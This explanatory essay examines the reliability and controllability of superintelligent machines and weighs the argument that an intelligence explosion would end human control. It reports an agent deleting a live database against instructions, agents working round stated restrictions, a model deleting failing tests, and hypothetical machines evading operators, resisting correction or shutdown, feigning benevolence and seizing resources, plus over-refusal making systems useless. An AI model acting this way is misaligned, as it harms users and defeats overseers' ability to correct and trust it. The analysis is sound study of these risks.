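# Reliability and controllability of superintelligent machines

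## What reliable, controllable and helpful mean for a superintelligent machine

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, though many of the largest AI organisations hope to build its precursor, a machine about as capable as an ordinary person in all areas, within a decade. A central question of AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do harm and how to prevent it, is whether people could depend on a superintelligence, direct it and stop it. The question is older than the technology. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, were both writing about intelligent machines in 1950.

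Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does its intended job, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Controllability is how well people can direct, correct and stop a system, including when it would otherwise act differently. Helpfulness is how well a system's work serves its users' purpose. All three differ from capability, which is what a system can achieve at its best or on average.

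*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, illustrates its standard for superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group, and might need a tenth of the time. A program that plays superhuman Go does not qualify because it does only one thing. The report adds that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit every machine. Its underlying measure, the Legg–Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score measures capability but does not show how performance varies across tasks, so two machines with the same score could fail very differently. One might fall slightly short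 on every task, while the other did brilliantly on almost all of them and disastrously on a handful.

The existing systems closest to superintelligent machines are language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to behave usefully. Much of the second stage is training by reward. A reward function assigns a number to what the system does in a given situation, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The number might come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from people's ratings of answers. In both cases the score is a proxy for what the developers want, and the network learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what they intended. Alignment is the match between the goals a system acts on and those its makers or users intend. A language model becomes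 an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and let it plan, act, read the results and continue over many steps.

Genewein and colleagues list several things that AI had done by late 2026. It constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. It proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, and wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checked proofs. It helped to move the 500,000-line codebase of Bun, a programming tool, from one language to another in under two weeks. It also found and validated nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. But agents also make basic mistakes. In 2025 an assistant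 from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links incidents of this kind to immature safety practices among the people who build and run agents.

### Reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why this definition cannot be applied unchanged to AI agents. It requires a clear notion of failure, but an agent can get the right result in a dangerous way. It requires knowing what demands the system will face and how often, but an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. It also requires fixed operating conditions, but the software and data around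 an agent change. These problems would presumably be worse for a superintelligence, because people would want to use it for tasks that nobody had managed before.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at what aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control demand of a system in practice. They found four recurring concerns and turned each into quantities they could measure in 15 models.

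Consistency means behaving the same way under identical conditions. The tester runs each task several times, computes (2p − 1)² from the success rate p, and averages the results over all tasks. An airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04, close to the zero that a coin toss would score. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1 by design, because people can plan around a machine that always fails at the same things.

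Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The measure is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances can be as ordinary as a tool timing out, a database returning its columns in a new order, or a customer writing "end my plan" where the test set had "cancel my subscription".

Predictability concerns whether a system can predict when it is likely to fail, and it has two parts. Calibration means that when an agent reports 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome,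 captures both parts. That agent's score is 0.21. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures has a score of about 0.03.

The last dimension is bounded severity, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety. Here the quantity of interest is expected harm:

expected harm = (probability of a violation) × (average severity when a violation occurs)

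A violation is a breach of a constraint set in advance, such as a ban on deleting files, and its severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a minor breach in four tasks out of a hundred has an expected harm of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. An agent that commits a grave breach in one task out of a hundred has the same expected harm, 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, though few people would consider the two equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they worry about a related problem, that good scores on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

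The scale's upper limit of 1 suits refunds and bookings, but it is a bigger difficulty for superintelligence. If a machine could do harm a billion times worse than the worst customer-service blunder, a one-in-a-billion chance of that harm per task would carry as much expected harm as making that blunder on every task. Aviation regulators already aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, even though the damage an aircraft can do has a known limit.

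All four dimensions concern ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attack or whether the system is pursuing the right goal. Control is also needed because, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it works towards something its user never wanted.

### Control

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) uses the example of a self-driving car to distinguish four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a car told "Please stop the car!" stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives on to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it has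 concluded that exercise would do them good.

With each step in this series, the machine interprets more and the passenger has less say. Each position can fail in its own way. Literal obedience causes a pile-up. Aligned control fails if the passenger has smelled smoke, because driving to the rest stop is then the wrong guess and possibly a fatal one. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes that people can keep control or hand it over, but that neither choice gives them both control and safety, because people in charge may issue contradictory or malicious orders.

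That conclusion depends on a demanding standard. Yampolskiy chooses to consider the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that safety cannot be partial when human survival is at stake. But if control must guarantee good outcomes under any order from any person, then people have never controlled a government or an army either. The argument is better read as showing that control by itself does not make the controllers wise. It leaves open how much control people could have. Yampolskiy also describes a distinction, common in the literature, between two kinds of control methods. Capability control limits what a machine can do, through confinement, off-switches or tripwires, while motivational control shapes its goals. The prevailing view, he says, is that capability control is at best a stopgap against a superintelligence.

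In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from the people instead of the machine. They complain that writers on loss of control seldom say what control is. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a lottery win, which no honest method can reliably bring about.

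They set four conditions, and a thermostat illustrates most of them. Take an office whose owner wants the temperature within two degrees of 20°C.

- The owner must be able to set the goal, and to re-set it when circumstances change.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses the temperature, decides what to do, intervenes, and then starts again.
- The system needs requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for enough capacity to counter whatever the surroundings throw at it. The boiler must cope with a blizzard. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year fails this test however strong the boiler is, and so does a strong boiler whose settings never let it run at full power.
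- The goals of the parts must align with the goal of the whole. A thermostat has no goals of its own, so here Chin and colleagues turn to a delivery company and its drivers. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after hours is irrelevant to the company, but the driver's goals on the road have to fit the company's.

Two consequences matter for superintelligence. First, control is relative to who has it and at what level. The delivery company controls when parcels arrive, but not how the drivers steer. Second, control is never absolute, because no system can counter every possible disturbance. Chin and colleagues also describe a tension between the third and fourth conditions. The more capacity a subordinate has, the more ways it can depart from its instructions, and rules that enforce alignment usually reduce what it can do. This tension would be acute with a superintelligence, since extraordinary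 capacity is the reason for building one.

Their account allows people to lose control without any machine gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. This is much broader than the usual definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, reserves "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A farmer ruined by hail has also lost some control in Chin's sense, but neither case has much bearing on whether an engineer could switch off a machine more intelligent than she is.

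*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) addresses that narrower problem. It defines controllability as a property of a running system that authorized people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain, and that stays useful when they don't intervene. The paper distinguishes this from alignment, which shapes what a system tends to do, because controllability is needed when that tendency is wrong. It lists five properties of a controllable system. Authority means that higher-priority commands override lower-priority ones. Interruptibility means that a stop command takes effect in time and closes off alternative routes to the same end. Runtime enforceability means that constraints bind the system during operation, rather than only being encouraged by training. Persistence means that the constraints survive long tasks and attempts to talk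 the system out of them. Auditability means that a log lets people check afterwards what happened.

Li and colleagues tested the distinction on agents built with OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They wrote 900 high-risk tasks, each with a safety or control condition and a forbidden behaviour. The agents carried on towards the forbidden outcome in 63% of tasks. Safety add-ons reduced this only to 58% or 59%. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added cautious wording, and continued by another route.

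The percentages should be read with care because Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with jailbreak techniques, which are prompts that trick a model into misbehaving. The failure rate therefore includes both agents that were tricked and agents that refused to yield. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5.2. Still, an agent that states a restriction and then works round it illustrates that a system can represent a rule correctly without being constrained by it.

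A working stop command is most valuable to people who are unsure whether a machine shares their goals. Perfect alignment would seem to make controllability redundant, because a machine that truly shared its users' goals would stop when they wanted it to, but nobody would know that alignment was perfect. A stop command may rely on the machine's own disposition to accept correction, which the literature calls corrigibility, or on outside mechanisms that work whatever the machine prefers, such as software that blocks a forbidden action.

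The two 2026 accounts are more similar than they appear. As Chin and colleagues use the term, a passenger on the way to hospital is in control if the car reliably gets there, even if the passenger never touches the brake. Their definition also requires that people can reset their goals. If the passenger decides halfway to turn back and the car drives on, control fails on both accounts because the car doesn't follow the passenger's new goal. This case matters most for superintelligence because people's goals will change and their first instructions will contain mistakes.

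### How the three properties come apart

Chin's definition of control includes reliability, since it uses the word "reliably". If controllability is defined more narrowly, as the power to direct, correct and stop a machine, then a machine can be reliable, controllable or helpful without being the other two.

Imagine a superintelligence that runs a national electricity grid. For years it keeps the supply steady, forecasts its own faults accurately and limits each one to a few streets. It also gets around every attempt by the operators to change its settings. This machine is reliable but uncontrollable. It would score near the top on all four dimensions, unless someone had listed obedience to the operators among the constraints. Nothing appears wrong until people want the grid run differently, and by then the machine's competence makes it harder to correct.

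Conversely, a machine can be controllable but unreliable, a combination familiar from present-day coding assistants. For example, a machine that designs chemical syntheses might halt the moment anyone tells it to and accept every correction, but get one design in ten wrong, with no pattern or warning. The machine is still useful to a chemist who can spot a bad design before anyone mixes the chemicals. If the designs are too complex for her to check, she can stop the machine but has no way of knowing when she should.

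A machine can also be reliable and controllable but of little use. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time, which is consistent but defeats the tool's purpose. Excessive caution could make a superintelligence similarly useless. If its makers feared what it might do, they might confine it so tightly that it answered every request for a new cancer drug with a correct list of the drugs doctors already use. It would be dependable and obedient, but producing that list doesn't require a superintelligence. Li and colleagues accept that control makes systems less useful in this way, through excessive refusals and needless interruptions, but argue that this is justified where the risks are high. However, a company whose safe machine is useless has a strong reason to loosen the constraints.

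### What makes a failure matter

The same error can be a nuisance in one setting and a disaster in another, depending mostly on the stakes, the machine's autonomy, whether people can reverse the damage, and how often the machine acts.

The severity term in the expected-harm formula represents the stakes. Autonomy determines whether anyone can catch an error before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews a suggestion before using it loses a minute if the suggestion is bad, but when an agent acts alone, its output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the standard of reliability should rise with autonomy, and that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Autonomy is partly a choice, so people can make a system safer by limiting it. This becomes harder if the machine works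 much faster than its reviewers, or if they cannot follow what it has done.

Whether an error can be reversed determines when control has to work. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, and correcting that afterward is good enough. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, so control is only useful if it acts before the deletion. Loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, is the extreme case because people lose the means of repairing anything else.

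Even a very small chance of failure per action makes failure likely over enough actions. If each action carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious failure, a machine that takes a million actions has about a 63% chance of failing seriously at least once. Human experts rarely take a million consequential actions in a career. A superintelligence might take that many in an afternoon because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, it may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

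The copies also undermine the assumption that failures are independent. Human professionals make different mistakes, so one surgeon's blind spot seldom affects other surgeons' operations, but identical copies share their flaws. Suppose a million copies face the same situation, and a flaw they all share has a one-in-a-million chance of causing them to fail. The expected number of failures is one, the same as for a million independent machines that each have that chance of failing. The independent machines would typically produce zero, one or two failures, which people could find and repair, while the copies would almost always produce none but about one time in a million would all fail at once.

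## The argument that an intelligence explosion would end human control

The best-known argument about superintelligence concerns a machine that pursues the wrong goal so well that nobody can stop it. The argument grew out of a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

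In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that people who quote Good's passage usually leave out the proviso. The proviso matters because Good expected the machine, not its makers, to work out how to control it. This is close to circular, because advice about control is only worth following if the machine giving it is already honest and cooperative, and people who could be sure of that would hardly need the advice.

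Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. In a biographical note from 1998, which Good's former assistant showed to Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

Turing had been gloomier from the start. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for BBC radio, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists the talk as an early argument that machine takeover would quickly follow machine intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), by a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage, including its proviso,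 but objected that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

Later writers turned these remarks into an argument, chief among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit organisation. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a full recent statement. Combined with Good's reasoning, it comes down to six premises:

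1. Machines will design better machines, until they far exceed people.
2. The resulting machine will pursue goals.
3. By default, those goals will differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. Most goals make survival and resources useful, so the machine will seek both and resist correction.
5. The machine's advantage will defeat people's attempts to correct it.
6. Nobody will be able to undo the failure.

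If all six claims are true, building a superintelligence ends human control for good. MIRI goes further and expects human extinction, which its research leadership considers more than 90% likely unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

None of this predicts a machine that is bad at its job. A machine that gets one chemical synthesis in ten wrong is incompetent at serving people. A machine that runs the electricity grid beautifully while it evades its operators is competent at something else. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* considers a machine that aims for the wrong state of the world much more dangerous than one that does incidental damage. Evidence for one problem is also poor evidence for the other. The Replit assistant that deleted a live database blundered, and a machine prone to such blunders would probably also bungle a bid for power. (How far the errors of abler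 systems are erratic is a matter for experiment.)

### Machines will design better machines

MIRI argues that human-level intelligence is not a natural stopping point for AI. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas an AI company can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. Machines can also already do part of the work of designing AI. Much of AI research is software engineering, as are the Bun migration and the Linux patches that Genewein and colleagues list.

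The dispute is about speed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and attacks the growth that would have to follow. Exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. An equation that gives these figures, to within rounding, is

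dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

where I is the machine's ability, starting at 1, and k is ln 2 ÷ 18 per month. The bracket represents the effort that goes into improvement, a fixed amount from people and a growing amount from the machine. The I outside the bracket represents an assumption that further gains get easier: a machine twice as able needs half as much effort for its next unit of ability. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom based this on past progress in hardware and software. Everything depends on it. If each unit always took the same effort, the outer I would vanish and growth would be merely exponential. If the effort per unit rose in proportion to ability, growth would settle down to a straight line.

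Thorstad expects improvement to get harder, because researchers pick the easy ideas first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips followed Moore's law, doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because of vast increases in labour and capital. Fast growth also tends to stop. A 1960 model of population growth projected an infinite human population by 2026.

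The chip figures can also support the case for an explosion. Capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times in those 43 years while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. Suppose the researchers had been programs running on the chips. Each doubling would have let the same number of chips run twice as many researchers, while the next doubling needed only 14% more research. The doublings would have come faster and faster, although each was harder than the last. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* reports the general version of this reply, by Erdil and Besiroglu, which is that growth can still explode if the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

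That calculation is generous, since running more programs cannot speed up a chip factory or a long experiment, and does not make each program more intelligent. The *Summary* gives Thorstad's view that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. Still, the objection weakens Bostrom's 18-month timetable much more than it weakens the claim that machines will eventually design machines more capable than any person. Thorstad does not call an explosion physically impossible, but he thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which it lacks.

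### The machine will pursue goals

MIRI calls a machine goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or emotions. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) makes a similar point about homing missiles, which behave as if they were motivated. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program. No opponent can persuade it to go easy, and when someone blocks its plan, it immediately finds another. MIRI thinks large projects require the same fixed goal and flexible tactics, because every long plan runs into surprises.

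*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a machine able to build stadiums will look goal-directed in many ways. A reader replied that a machine that could outwit all of humanity would be dangerous if it had any long-term goal slightly different from people's. The author answered that the essay assumed only that the machine builds stadiums, not that it has a goal of building them.

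I think the author is right about what follows from competence. → 

A machine that manages the construction of a stadium has to replan when the steel arrives late, but it need not do anything more once the stadium opens. The rest of the argument depends on the machine having a goal that outlasts the task, and competence at long tasks does not by itself give it one.

### The goals will be the wrong ones

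Developers write a learning procedure, and the procedure produces a network that nobody fully understands. MIRI sees two ways for this to go wrong. First, developers may choose a bad goal. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Christof Koch's review of Bostrom's book in Scientific American, gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make people happy, and which therefore implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Second, developers may choose a sound goal but the network may acquire a different one. MIRI considers this the more basic problem, because developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a network or for checking that it is there. MIRI cites evolution as a precedent. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they acquired a taste for sweet and fatty food. This taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented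 junk food.

MIRI also argues that because most possible goals would be very bad for people, humanity is likely to end up with a machine that has such a goal. The LessWrong essay parodies this argument by reasoning that a stranger probably has more than a million children, since the number of children is a non-negative 32-bit integer and almost all such integers exceed a million. The mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely and ignore what else is known. People who know how families work don't consider all those integers equally likely, and training does not pick goals evenly from all possible goals either.

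The parody refutes the lottery argument but not the precedent from evolution, which describes a mechanism. As a current example, a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* said that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. One would expect this if training rewards passed tests. It is good evidence that training can instil a wrong habit, but much weaker evidence that it instils a lasting goal that a machine would defend against its makers. The precedent from evolution is also ambiguous, since most people still care a great deal about their children.

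### Most goals make survival and resources useful

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means are useful for very different final goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-modifying systems would tend to exploit scarce resources to the full. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues concluded that a superintelligence could endanger people without malice. It might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes, and people need some of that energy to live. Shutdown is also an obstacle to such a machine, whatever its goals are, because it can't work towards them while it is off.

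Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence conflates two claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Sharadin challenges the first claim in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, because it needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Sharadin argues that neither the probabilistic accounts nor those based on fit support the conclusion that such agents would be dangerous.

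In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis for agents whose desires are chosen at random. Such agents are biased towards, among other things, choices that leave less to chance and keeping their present desires. (Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.) But such biases can be small. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A machine might likewise want some power, but not strongly enough to seek anyone's extinction.

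A simple calculation shows where the thesis has force. Suppose a machine expects to achieve an amount p of its goal if it behaves, and p′ if it seizes more resources, but runs a risk q that people stop it and it achieves nothing. Seizure pays only if

(1 − q)p′ > p

A machine that is 99% certain to finish a bridge design can gain at most one percentage point by seizing more computers, so a risk of failure above 1% is enough to deter it. If the goal is to produce as many designs as possible, and more computers would multiply the output by a thousand, seizing them is worthwhile even at a 99% risk of failure. Open-ended goals are therefore the dangerous ones. A reply to the LessWrong essay, arguing from the opposing side, similarly concedes that subgoals converge as the goal's time horizon goes to infinity. The calculation also shows that instrumental convergence depends on how easily people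 could stop the machine, because an overwhelming advantage brings the risk of failure close to zero and makes even small gains worth taking.

Some optimists expect a superintelligence to keep people around because trade benefits even the stronger partner. MIRI counters that people stopped "trading" with horses once cars did the work better, and sent the surplus horses to glue factories.

### The machine's advantage will defeat correction

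Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) warns that people may react too slowly to control their machines, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. Vinge applied the point to confinement, imagining a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and over several such years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also open the door. Vinge argued that building rules into the machine's mind would not solve the problem either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

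MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that their research wouldn't speed up as much as their thinking, because experiments take time, but expects them to need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an unsafe machine might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

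This argument assumes that people would face a superintelligence without help from other machines. Critics in the LessWrong discussion think this assumption is the weakest part of MIRI's case. MIRI had written that once AI can do something at all, it very soon far surpasses any human. One participant who defended the broader point conceded that Go programs took about eight years to get from playing passably to vastly outplaying people, and chess programs about forty. If machines roughly as able as people exist for several years before a superintelligence does, researchers can study how they go wrong, use them for safety research and use them to guard their successors. One critic judged that three years with such machines would make a takeover about three times less likely, but still put the chance of a takeover at around 35%.

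A defender of MIRI replied that the hopeful scenarios for such a period tend to fail together, so adding up their separate chances overstates the total chance of a good outcome. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify leaving the period out. The premise is most convincing if the machine arrives suddenly and people face it unaided, so Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth matter as much here as they do for the first premise.

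### Nobody will be able to undo the failure

MIRI argues that engineers couldn't learn from failures here as they normally do, because people can safely test only machines too weak to take over, and the method has to work on the first machine that is strong enough. A participant in the discussion compared this to raising a dragon. What people learn from a harmless baby dragon has to work, at the first attempt, on an adult that can burn down the city, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up.

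A critic replied that a change of circumstances is not in itself a reason to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another participant contrasted cars, whose crash tests closely resemble real crashes, with satellites, which engineers can test only under the Earth's gravity. The defender of the dragon comparison then supposed that 24 things change between the safe conditions and the dangerous ones. If researchers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, the remaining six will be surprises, and any of them might be fatal.

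Both sides accept that if a machine is working against the people who test it, its good behaviour while it has no chance of seizing power is little evidence of what it would do if it had one. They disagree about machines that are not working against their testers. A machine with no hidden purpose would resemble the satellite, because it would be new and hard to test but would not be looking for gaps in the tests. Engineers could then learn a good deal from gradual progress.

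### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument for losing control does not depend on an intelligence explosion. If people built a superintelligence slowly and entirely by their own efforts, its goals could still be wrong and it could still resist correction. Self-improvement matters because it shortens the time for finding and repairing mistakes. Koch argues that the danger depends more on a machine's goals than on its intelligence, since a narrow program told to maximise investment returns at all costs might start a war to profit from the shares it had bought.

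Irreversibility adds little as a separate premise, because people who cannot correct a machine cannot undo what it does. It matters in practice because it limits how much they can learn by trial and error. The argument needs only a weak version of instrumental convergence, since human control ends if the machine has reason to resist correction and succeeds. Extinction would require the machine to pursue resources to the point of leaving people nothing to live on.

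The argument therefore rests on three claims: the machine will have a wrong goal that outlasts its tasks, this goal will give it reason to resist correction, and it will be able to resist. The first has the weakest support, since the evidence from training shows bad habits more clearly than lasting goals. For all three to hold with a probability of 90%, each would need a probability of about 97% on average, given the ones before it. If each has a probability of 70%, the probability that all three hold is 34%, close to the LessWrong critic's estimate.

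## Whether safe goals survive repeated self-improvement

Even if the makers of the first self-improving machine get its goals right, whatever made it safe has to survive every redesign in any intelligence explosion that follows. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a million successive changes to the code, all of which must avoid catastrophe. They argue that a machine can learn from a failed tactic and try again, but one that has accidentally changed its own goals has no reason to change them back.

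### The arithmetic of generations

If each generation keeps the safe goals with probability 0.99, the chance that they last n generations is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 generations. For a machine to have a 99% chance of keeping its safe goals through a million changes, the risk per change must be no more than about one in a hundred million.

The risk may not stay the same, however. If it starts at 0.01 and halves with each generation, the chance that the goals survive for ever is

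0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × … ≈ 0.98

More generally, let pₙ be the chance that generation n loses the safe goals, given that every earlier generation kept them. The chance that the goals survive for ever is the product of all the terms (1 − pₙ). If no pₙ equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The halving risks add up to 0.02, so the goals could survive for ever. But risks can fall towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as 0.01, 0.01/2, 0.01/3 and so on do, and then the goals are certain to be lost eventually.

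"Eventually" can be a long time, though. With those same risks, the goals have about an 87% chance of lasting a million generations. A real explosion would have a finite number of generations, so what matters in practice is how much risk accumulates before it stops. If each generation doubles the machine's ability, a thousandfold gain takes ten generations, and a 1% risk at each leaves a 90% chance of success. If each generation adds only 1% to the machine's ability, the same gain takes almost 700 generations, and the chance of success falls to about 0.1%. Small changes are presumably less risky than large ones, but to give the same overall chance of success, their risk would have to shrink roughly in proportion to their size.

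The figure of 0.37 also assumes that the generations are independent. In practice they would share tests and blind spots. If there is a 50% chance that the method for checking successors is flawless, and a 50% chance that it lets through a fatal change 2% of the time in each generation, the first generation still has a 0.99 chance of being safe, but the chance of getting through 100 generations rises to 0.57. Dependence can also make things worse. If a slight drift in one generation's goals makes it a poorer judge of the next, the risk grows instead of staying at 1%.

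If people caught and reversed nine out of ten losses of safe goals, the risk of a lasting loss would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 per generation, and the chance of safe goals lasting 100 generations would be about 0.90. But people could do this only if they could still overrule a machine after its goals had gone wrong.

### Why a machine would protect its goals

A self-improving machine may not lose its goals at random, because it has a reason to preserve them. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine will usually try to keep its goals, since it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. A machine that wants to preserve books would resist being altered to enjoy burning them, because it would foresee that the altered version would burn them. Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knows would make him want to.

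If this is right, each generation works to keep the risk low, and a more capable generation should be better at it. This is the best reason to hope that the risk shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next for the total to stay small.

But the argument applies to any goals, good or bad. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would protect that goal just as carefully, including from the people trying to correct it. The argument also doesn't cover safe behaviour that isn't part of the machine's goals. If a machine asks permission before acting only because training made it a habit, it might remove the habit from its successor as a waste of time.

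Yudkowsky and colleagues also add the condition that the machine must correctly foresee the results of its own modifications. Gandhi can refuse the pill because he knows what it does. A machine designing a more intelligent successor is closer to a Gandhi offered a pill that will make him much cleverer but whose other effects he doesn't know. Each generation would be a better judge than the last, but its successor would also be more complicated, and nobody knows whether the machines' judgment or their complexity would grow faster.

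### What a machine can prove about its successor

In the 2010s researchers at MIRI asked whether a machine could be certain that its successor was safe. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's paper "Vingean Reflection", explains that a machine cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly, which is sometimes possible. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not show that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones.

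Researchers say that a property "tiles" if it repeats from one version of an agent to the next, as a tile repeats across a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define the term more exactly, saying that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a cautious machine with a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component can suggest a different action, but must supply a proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. The machine checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

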